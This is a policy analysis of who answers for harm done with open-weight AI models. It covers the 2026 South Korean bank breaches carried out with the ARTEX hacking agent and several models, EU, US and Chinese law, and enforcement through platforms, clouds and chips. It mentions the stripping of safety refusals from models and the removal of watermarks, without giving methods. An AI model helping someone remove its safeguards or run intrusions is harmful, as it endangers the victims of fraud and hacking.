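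It can be hard to show even that a model was involved, since a phishing email written by a model looks much like one written by a person. A hosted service can mark its model's output, for example with a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open-weight model can leave such marks out, or remove any that the developer built into the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that watermarks still make misuse less anonymous, but they help only against people who leave them in place.

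The model version is harder to identify when it derives from another model, because the public pages of derivative models often don't name the parent. Investigators usually need records from an internet provider, a payment company or a seized computer to find the operator. Fault is more a legal question than a technical one, and the answer depends on which law the victim can use.

### The South Korean bank breaches

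A series of attacks on South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 is the best-documented test of these steps. The attacks came to light on 30 September. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank reported that the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers were exposed (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89.

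The totals then grew quickly. By 5 November, the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, had counted 40 leaks at 37 companies, involving more than 470,000 records and the theft of about 1 billion won ($745,000), according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The count covers every leak since 30 September and does not establish that the same attacker was behind them all.

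Most of the public evidence about the attacker comes from CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike, an American security company, found servers where the attacker had left some directories open. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the directories held the settings of a tool called ARTEX and session histories from Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model write and run code.

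ARTEX is an AI agent that tests networks for weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer who goes by "Autumn" published it on GitHub in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report. The tool has no model of its own and must connect to one. In the attack on South Korean banks, it mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and the attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6.

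CrowdStrike could therefore show that AI was involved and name several of the models within about a week, but only because the attacker had made a mistake. No law had required anyone to keep those files.

The case is a weaker example of a privately run model than it first appears. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, but CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached V4.1-Flash through a reseller, a company that sells access to models on other people's servers. If so, the attacker didn't run the DeepSeek model, and the reseller may have logs and payment records that would not exist for a private copy. It is unclear where GLM-5.3 ran. The breaches, which the House Homeland Security Committee presents as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models, are better evidence of what attackers can do with such models than of the harm done by private copies.

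Identifying the attacker has been much harder. In one session, someone asked Claude Code to draft a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in China's Guangdong province, and CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker. But Lee notes that the same person first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19. A man who answered the phone at a number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, CrowdStrike cannot confirm the link. It has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese.

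The police opened a formal investigation on 6 October and within days enlarged the team from 28 people to 43 (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*). They had linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks, but most only hid the attacker's real traces. They also didn't know whether the attacker was one person or a group. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case. No public report up to early December 2026 mentions an arrest.

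Korean investigators had the same difficulty before these attacks. They had identified the attackers in only two of 18 suspected overseas attacks on financial companies since 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). Both of those cases appear to involve ransomware gangs, which usually name themselves when they demand payment. Private models can make attackers harder to identify, but much of the difficulty comes from attackers working across borders and disguising their internet addresses.

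Traces of ARTEX don't identify its user either. In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that a hacking group had also combined the tool with DeepSeek. By then ARTEX's developer had stopped publishing new versions and made the project closed-source, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This didn't affect existing copies, just as withdrawing published weights doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

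So far, the banks have had to answer for the breaches. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest banks. Shinhan's president promised to compensate customers in full for any losses, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *신한은행장 "2만5천명 고객정보 유출…손해 전액 보상"* (2026). The chairman of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the government's early response had been inadequate and said that executives would be held accountable for serious security failures or negligence. The commission also planned to check security at 580 companies by the end of November. The banks are easy to find and controlled the data, and customers can claim against them without knowing anything about the attacker's model.

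### Who could be liable along a chain of four parties

A simpler, hypothetical case shows how the evidence runs out when someone does use a private copy. A company publishes an open-weight model. Someone else modifies it so that it no longer refuses requests, then uploads the result under a pseudonym. A toolmaker builds that version into a program that breaks into online accounts, and a thief uses the program at home to steal a family's savings.

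| Party | Possible claim or charge | Evidence likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Negligence or product liability | Proof that the thief used this model, and that it was defective or carelessly released |
| Downstream modifier | Negligence, or helping a crime | The modifier's real name, and proof that they knew what others would do |
| Toolmaker | Product liability, or supplying a hacking tool | The toolmaker's real name, and proof of a criminal purpose |
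| Thief | Theft, fraud and hacking, and a civil claim for the money | The thief's identity |

The case against the thief is legally simple because the family doesn't have to prove anything about the model. If the police seize the thief's computer, they may find the program and trace it to the modified version. Without the computer, they may never learn that a model was involved.

The person who modified the model probably never met the thief. Criminal law generally punishes people who help with a crime only if they knew of it or intended it, and someone who uploads an unrestricted model for anyone to use can plausibly deny both. The toolmaker is in a worse position because a program that breaks into accounts has fewer innocent uses, though security testers use similar programs.

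The developer is the easiest party to find and often the richest, but it has the weakest connection to the theft. It can argue that someone else sabotaged its model, and that the thief would otherwise have used a different one. The Korean attacker switched between models from several companies, which would make it hard to prove that the theft depended on any single model.

### What the EU's new product liability law covers

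The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Weights published before then, such as those of GLM-5.3, appear to remain under the 1985 directive it replaces, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software.

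Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion would probably cover a hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model for free. It would not cover a company that charges for its model, or one that gives the model away in exchange for personal data, unless it uses the data only to improve security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Courts will also have to decide whether weights published without the training code are "open-source software". A company that builds an excluded model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

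A modifier can become the manufacturer by substantially changing a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it commercially. The directive sets no computation threshold, unlike the AI Act's test for when a modifier becomes a provider. Where product-safety rules don't settle the matter, a change is substantial if it increases the risk and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee. Oddly, a developer that predicted the removal of its safeguards might therefore remain the manufacturer of the modified model, while one that never considered it could pass the role to the modifier.

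*The Open-Weight Paradox* lists product liability for "deployers of modified models" as a remedy for removed safeguards. That would cover more parties than the directive, which makes manufacturers liable and, in some cases, importers and sellers. A company that only uses a model someone else modified is normally none of these.

The directive covers few of the losses that a hacker or fraudster usually causes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Its recitals distinguish leaked data from corrupted data, and exclude purely financial loss and breaches of privacy. The family in the example could therefore not recover its savings under the directive, even from a developer that admitted a defect, though it could claim for photographs if the thief had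 wiped them. A European bank customer whose income and phone number were leaked, as happened to Shinhan's customers, would also have no claim under the directive. Data-protection law would give that customer a claim, but mainly against the bank.

The directive makes defects easier to prove for the losses it covers. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. But a developer has no logs from a private copy to disclose.

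The claimant would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A developer would reply that the model was safe until someone tampered with it. The claimant could answer that a safeguard anyone can remove for a few thousand dollars was never adequate. No court has decided between these arguments for open-weight models.

When the developer is outside the EU, the directive lets victims claim instead against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. But a free download often has no importer, and the AI Act exempts many open-source developers from appointing a representative.

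### The proposal the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including claims for losses that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a victim proved that the defendant was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did.

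Under the proposal, the presumption would have applied to someone using AI for personal purposes only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. A person who ran a model after removing its safeguards might well have met that test. But the victim would still have had to find that person, and nothing in the proposal would have helped with that.

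In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims who want compensation for a purely financial loss therefore depend on national law, whose rules on fault and evidence differ between the 27 member states.

### Negligence and product claims in the United States

An American victim could sue for negligence by showing that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Several ordinary rules favour the developer of an open-weight model. Courts are reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime unless the crime was a foreseeable result of the first party's carelessness. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which would again hinder the family whose savings were stolen.

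Product liability claims don't always require proof of carelessness, but courts have long doubted whether information can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested that software might be treated differently. Model weights resemble both the book and software, since they are a working program that can also produce written instructions.

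*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) went further. The case concerned a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed if they concerned the app's design, but not if they concerned the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let a claim proceed against Google, which the family accused of helping to build its models into the app. The ruling only allowed the case to go ahead, and the parties later settled. The ruling would be harder to use against a developer that published its model's weights but did not help build them into a product.

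California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers downstream modifiers as well as large companies. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they did not cause it, and those are the stronger arguments for an open-weight developer.

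### Offences aimed at tools and their users

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by prohibiting a tool or an act outright. Britain's Crime and Policing legislation, which the government introduced in 2025, criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused produced an image or that anyone suffered a loss. Police who find such a generator on someone's computer have probably also found its operator. The ban on adapting generators also covers people who fine-tune an ordinary image model for this purpose, however little computation they use.

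The AI Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act, prohibits similar uses. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images, audio or video of identifiable people made without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban is strong against companies that sell "nudify" apps, because prohibited practices carry the Act's highest fines. But the Act does not treat a person who uses AI privately as a deployer, so the ban appears to leave that person to national criminal law.

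Neither law has been in force long enough to judge by its results. Older offences, which punish people for making or sharing the images, have produced more evidence:

- South Korea's police recorded 1,202 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2024 and caught 682 suspects, about 80% of them teenagers.
- Europol announced in February 2025 that an operation across 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. The main suspect ran a website that sold access to AI-generated child abuse images.

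The Korean figures look far better than those for the bank hacks, where two attackers were identified in 18 hacks, but the offences are very different. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake often knows the victim, perhaps from school, and lives in the same country. Many offenders also use hosted services, so the figures don't show that police are good at finding people who run models privately. In Europol's case, investigators could follow a website and its paying customers.

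In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on his home computer to make thousands of obscene images of children. The investigation began because Instagram reported that he had sent such images to a teenager, not because anyone had noticed him making them. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material. The other charges, including production and distribution, went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

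Prosecutors of these offences do not have to prove a defect or a loss, and sometimes do not have to identify the model's version. They still need a suspect, and the police usually find one only when that person sends something to someone else.

Hacking tools are also much harder to ban in this way. A generator of child abuse images has no legitimate use outside authorised testing, but banks pay security testers to attack their systems with tools like ARTEX. Britain's Computer Misuse Act therefore makes supplying such a tool a crime only if the supplier intends it for an offence or believes that someone is likely to use it for one. ARTEX's GitHub page told people not to use it against live systems. That disclaimer may have been insincere, but a prosecutor would need evidence of that.

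American law draws a similar line for publishers. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers, and a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue its publisher. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Few developers of general-purpose models will concede such intent. The court's reasoning would apply better to someone who advertises to fraudsters a model stripped of its safeguards.

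### Whether responsibility should follow control

One way to divide responsibility among so many parties is to ask what each could have done differently. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, argues that publishing a model's weights splits up decisions that the operator of a hosted model would make alone. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to release it. A hosting platform decides which files to check and what to show about their origin. Whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what to log. He holds users responsible for deliberate misuse.

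Buytaert draws on his experience with Drupal. If someone runs a fraudulent website on it, he holds the site's owner responsible, not the project, but he holds the project's volunteers responsible for how they handle a security flaw in their code. He also compares AI to cars, where manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for a resulting crash.

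This principle gives sensible answers for the Korean breaches. The attacker is responsible for the crime, and the banks are responsible for weak security. The reseller would have to explain how it chose and monitored its customers, and ARTEX's developer would have to explain why he published an attack tool with little more than a warning. But the principle doesn't guarantee that anyone would be compensated. In the invented case, the modifier and the thief had the most control over the harm and are the hardest to find. If the developer's responsibility ended when its control did, the family would have nobody left to claim from.

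The main objection is that giving up control is itself a decision with predictable results, since any developer of a capable open-weight model can expect people to strip its safeguards. Buytaert largely accepts this and counts the release among the decisions a developer must answer for. He writes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release might be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control.

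The disagreement is therefore about how specifically a developer must foresee misuse. A bartender can see that a particular customer is drunk, while a developer knows only that someone among thousands of users will misuse the model. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that general awareness of such sales and failure to do more to stop them did not amount to aiding and abetting. By that reasoning, a developer is not an accomplice merely because it knows that some users will be criminals.

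In a negligence case, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have published the model. The developer is a company the court can find, and it holds the evidence, including which tests it ran with the safeguards removed, what they revealed, and how much the model added to what existing models could already do. OpenAI kept this kind of record when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before releasing it. A court could assess the decision to publish without identifying the person who ran the private copy, although the victim would still have to prove that this model caused the loss.

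Such a rule could discourage testing, because any danger a developer finds becomes evidence against it, and it can plead ignorance if it never looks. To prevent this, courts or legislators would have to treat failure to test a highly capable model as negligent in itself.

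## Where enforcement can still take hold

A court or regulator that finds a developer at fault may still be unable to make it pay. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies with few assets in Europe or the United States. European and American authorities can threaten such a company's local income or ask the Chinese government to act. They can also put duties on the businesses between the developer and the user, such as platforms that host the weights, cloud providers, and suppliers of chips, apps and payment services. How much these businesses can do depends heavily on the size of the model.

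### Penalising a developer in another country

The AI Act applies to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, as it does to a company in Paris. The Next Web notes that most of the companies the Act regulates are not European. If training Kimi K3 took more than 10^25 FLOP, as seems likely for a model of its size, Moonshot must meet all the Act's obligations for models with systemic risk.

Chinese developers have often neglected lighter forms of disclosure. EuroProspects cites a review of Chinese open models, conducted before enforcement began, which found that 88% were accessible in the EU but that developers had disclosed basic training data for only 12%. Even open-source providers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content. Some of the models may be too small to count as general-purpose, so those without disclosures didn't necessarily break the law.

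The Commission can fine a company in Beijing, but courts in the member states can collect the fine only from assets within their reach. European authorities have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. When the Dutch data-protection authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview said it had no business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. The authority then began investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

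Moonshot has more to lose than Clearview because it also sells access to its models. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since the release of Kimi K3. An order restricting the model could end those sales in the EU and would probably lead European cloud companies to drop it, but free copies would keep working. The penalty would therefore fall mainly on the hosted service, which is the only place where Moonshot can still screen requests.

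American officials have threatened more than they have done. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Sharma, and more than 230 technology companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any developer on the Entity List for distilling American models. Z.ai, which was added to the list in January 2025 for other reasons, released GLM-5.3 nineteen months later, and Americans could lawfully download it.

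A ban on downloading would face legal obstacles. The statute behind most US sanctions doesn't let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and in 2020 courts relied on that limit to block an order against TikTok. It is unclear whether weights count as such materials, or whether they are speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful.

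Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. That is roughly right for exports, because the export regulations exclude published technology. But the Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology entering the country, and in June 2024 it used that power to ban sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky. Existing users could keep using the program without penalty. A similar ban on a Chinese model could stop American companies from selling or hosting it, at least until a judge considered whether model weights are exempt as "informational materials."

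### What China requires of its own developers

Beijing can give Moonshot and Z.ai binding orders, but its main rules on generative AI apply to services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

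In China, providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have also had to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) judges that China's rules cover a model's output more completely than those of any other country it compares, but do not cover agents. A general AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023 but has not been passed.

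China's framework has much the same gap as the Western ones. The Interim Measures impose duties on the company behind a public chatbot, but they appear not to cover a firm in Shanghai that runs GLM-5.3 only for its own staff, or a user who runs it in Seoul. An official Chinese safety framework acknowledges that people can misuse open-source models, but the existing measures mostly target harmful content and security.

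Beijing also has reasons to want the weights published. Cheung and Wang quote the founder of DeepSeek as telling investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Published models let developers around the world contribute improvements and Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to models that people already use. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run the models offline, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. Openness also helps the companies get past the distrust of foreign customers; a Z.ai director said of the American market that "people just don't accept your API".

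### Beijing's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the state's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers that day, and the public could comment until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials had earlier raised possible limits on foreign access in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

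谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua on the commerce ministry's explanation of China's draft revision of its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. Letting foreigners use it through an API, website or app would not, nor would putting a lightweight version on a user's own device.

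The draft also sets thresholds for large models. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cites a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which gives them as more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Models trained on what China calls "important data" would face restrictions at any size, and the draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data".

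China's draft is nearly the reverse of the American directive of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from two hosted models. The draft leaves hosted access alone and applies when the weights leave the country, which gives Beijing a chance to stop a release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, Beijing was the only government that could have stopped the release with an order.

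For now the draft does little to stop such releases. Open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry says will be issued practically as soon as a company applies, and the controls don't cover technology already in the public domain. According to the CCTV-linked account, DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration and won the right to publish their models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions about this. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a commentary in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow but isn't doing so.

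Some Chinese scholars want Beijing to restrict the release of open models. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University that would require only a filing for ordinary open models but a security assessment for frontier models. Developers would in principle not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar publication of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. Tech Policy Press suggested in August that cyber threats to China's own interests could eventually lead Beijing to impose controls.

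### How much memory a model needs

Rules on clouds and chips can affect only people who need a cloud or a special chip. That depends mostly on memory, because a computer runs a model at a useful speed only if it can hold the weights in fast memory. The minimum is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

At 4 bits per weight, a common level of compression, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 7 × 10^9 × 4 ÷ 8 = 3.5 × 10^9 bytes, or 3.5 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes. The table adds three real models, including Beam, which the American start-up Reflection AI released in October 2026. It also shows how many data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory are needed to hold the weights, and how long the weights take to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

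| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte chips | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | None needed, a laptop will do | 5 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | 1 | 1.3 hours |
| Beam | 501 billion | 251 GB | 4 | 5.6 hours |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 11 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 31 hours |

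Actual memory requirements are somewhat higher, because the computer must also store the conversation and intermediate results. Rules on cloud computing or data-centre chips would not affect the small model. Anyone running Kimi K3 will usually have to rent chips or spend a great deal of money, so such rules could affect them.

The boundary can shift, however. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000, and two linked together can hold a trillion-parameter model, though they run it slowly. Compressing the weights further also saves memory but reduces quality somewhat. Small models also keep improving, partly through distillation from large ones. For now, though, the open-weight models that worry security agencies most are large.

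A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of such large models changes little, because few people have the computing power to use them at a scale that would threaten China. The engineer, whose company publishes weights, was considering only threats to China. A burglar needs to run only one copy for a few days, which takes much less computing power than serving millions of customers.

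### Hosting platforms

A platform such as Hugging Face records which account uploaded a model and how often people download it. It can test the file, require people to register before downloading it, or remove it, but it can't see what they do with downloaded copies.

The law gives platforms little reason to remove a model. The EU's Digital Services Act makes hosting companies act on illegal content once they know about it, but forbids governments to impose a general duty to search for it. A language model isn't illegal merely because it never refuses a request. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most liability for what users upload. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives them 48 hours after a valid request to delete sexual images made or shared without consent, but it doesn't cover the models that produce such images.

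Models made for sexual deepfakes provide the best evidence on what removal achieves. These are small add-ons to an image generator, each trained on photographs of one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 of them available for download, mainly on the platform Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women.

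In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depict real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had organised to re-upload them. If that count is comparable with the count of models Civitai hosted before the ban, about one in seven had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. Others probably moved to sites where nobody has counted them. Models of a particular person became harder to find, because Civitai had offered a searchable catalogue with sample pictures and the new copies often had uninformative names. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes as a result.

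Withdrawal by the developer has even less effect. Runway deleted its popular image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, and other users soon put a copy back on the same site. A platform can recognise an identical file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Comparing the weights themselves would catch more altered copies but would cost more.

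Someone who can't find a model on one platform can try another, perhaps in another country, or use a file-sharing network with no operator. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers reach its files through mirror sites. An American or European block would probably be easier to get around, since China has one of the world's most extensive censorship systems.

### Cloud companies

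Some cloud companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access to them, which makes them hosted models. Others rent out machines, and customers install whatever they like. These companies know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but they normally don't look at what is running on the machines. Some also sell "confidential computing", which encrypts a machine's memory so that the cloud company can't look.

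US officials have considered an order that would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It would work well for the first kind of service, but for the second, the cloud company would have to find out what each customer had installed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a less intrusive rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

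Such reports would rarely mention anyone who only runs a model. Renting 24 chips for Kimi K3 (three standard servers of eight) costs about $48 an hour at $2 per chip, which is ordinary spending for a small software company. Anthropic's researchers stripped the refusals from GLM-5.3 with only about $4,400 of computing, far below a reporting threshold meant for large training runs. Identity checks could still help after a crime, because police would have a name to start from.

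Anthropic's defences against distillation suggest what a company can do when it controls access. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It gave up some revenue to do this, and warned that copying would move to less protected services unless other companies adopted similar measures.

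If one cloud company turns away a customer who wants to misuse a model, that customer can go to a foreign competitor or a reseller, as the attacker who targeted the South Korean banks probably did. Every extra middleman costs money and may keep records, so checks by cloud companies can still make an attack slower and riskier.

### Chip suppliers and verification in hardware

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. AsiaOne reports that these controls have so far helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. The controls mainly limit how large a model a Chinese company can train and how many customers it can serve. They do not stop Americans, Europeans or Koreans from running the finished model, since people there can buy the chips lawfully.

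The controls may also weaken as Chinese hardware improves. Cheung and Wang report that, according to DeepSeek's founder, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their products the day it was released.

Export rules traditionally apply to the physical chip, so a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. Controls on remote access, such as those in the bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, are meant to close that gap by treating the rental like a shipment. They could slow the training of the next large Chinese model, because that takes thousands of chips for months and a data-centre owner would almost certainly notice such a large customer. Someone who rents eight chips for an afternoon under a false name is much harder to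 notice, and a control aimed at customers in China wouldn't apply to a criminal in another country.

Some proposals would build enforcement into the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to report where they are. Nvidia has since built optional software that can do this by timing messages. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most

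d = 200,000 × t ÷ 2

kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, or if the owner simply disconnects the chip, although a missing reply is itself a warning. It also needs the owner's trust. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the risk that its chips contained a tracking function or a remote off switch, which Nvidia denied.

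Location checks can show where a chip is, but not which model it runs. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check which models chips are used to train. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, and inspectors could later test whether the snapshots matched the training run the developer had declared. This could help two governments verify an agreement to limit large training runs.

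Enforcement built into chips would help very little with private copies of a published model. To block a forbidden model, a chip would have to recognise it, and a slightly altered copy would look different. Manufacturers could instead make chips that run only approved weights, but then nobody could fine-tune a model at home or in a university without permission. Either design would apply only to new chips, and a 7-billion-parameter model runs on an ordinary laptop processor, which none of these proposals covers.

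### App shops and payment firms

Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can install, and governments have used this power against DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from both app stores in Italy, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. Pressure through the app stores thus got a Chinese company to change its conduct in South Korea, but people in both countries could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them privately.

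The American law on TikTok is the clearest case of a ban enforced through intermediaries. It threatened app stores and hosting companies with penalties of up to $5,000 for each user, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. TikTok went dark within two days. It came back hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law, and the app stores restored it in February. The penalties made large companies comply at once, but the ban depended on the president's willingness to enforce it.

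App store enforcement also has large gaps. In January 2026 the watchdog Tech Transparency Project found 47 apps in Apple's App Store that could digitally undress people in photographs, and Apple then removed 28 of them. Most people who run models on a desktop computer install the software from a website, not an app store.

Payment firms have power over platforms that need income. Civitai had banned models of real people, but its card processor still stopped serving the platform in May 2025 because it allowed other sexual content. Civitai stayed online and took payment in other ways. Payment firms have no power over a free file on a site run by volunteers, and they are accountable to nobody when they decide which lawful material to cut off.

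### Public buyers

A government can refuse to buy products that contain a particular model without restricting anyone else, so this kind of rule raises the fewest legal doubts. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has passed works this way. In December 2025 the annual defence law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Two proposals from 2026 go further, and neither was law when Zhou described them in mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on models from "foreign entities of concern". Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill names ten Chinese developers and covers derivatives of their models, including those made by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation. It would therefore restrict Nvidia's compressed copy of GLM-5.2, and could also restrict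 a new American model trained largely on Kimi's answers.

To comply, a contractor would have to know which earlier models its own were built from, and public Hugging Face pages often don't show this. An honest contractor might avoid any model with unclear origins, while a less careful one could sign a declaration that nobody can check, though a false statement to a federal buyer carries serious penalties if discovered.

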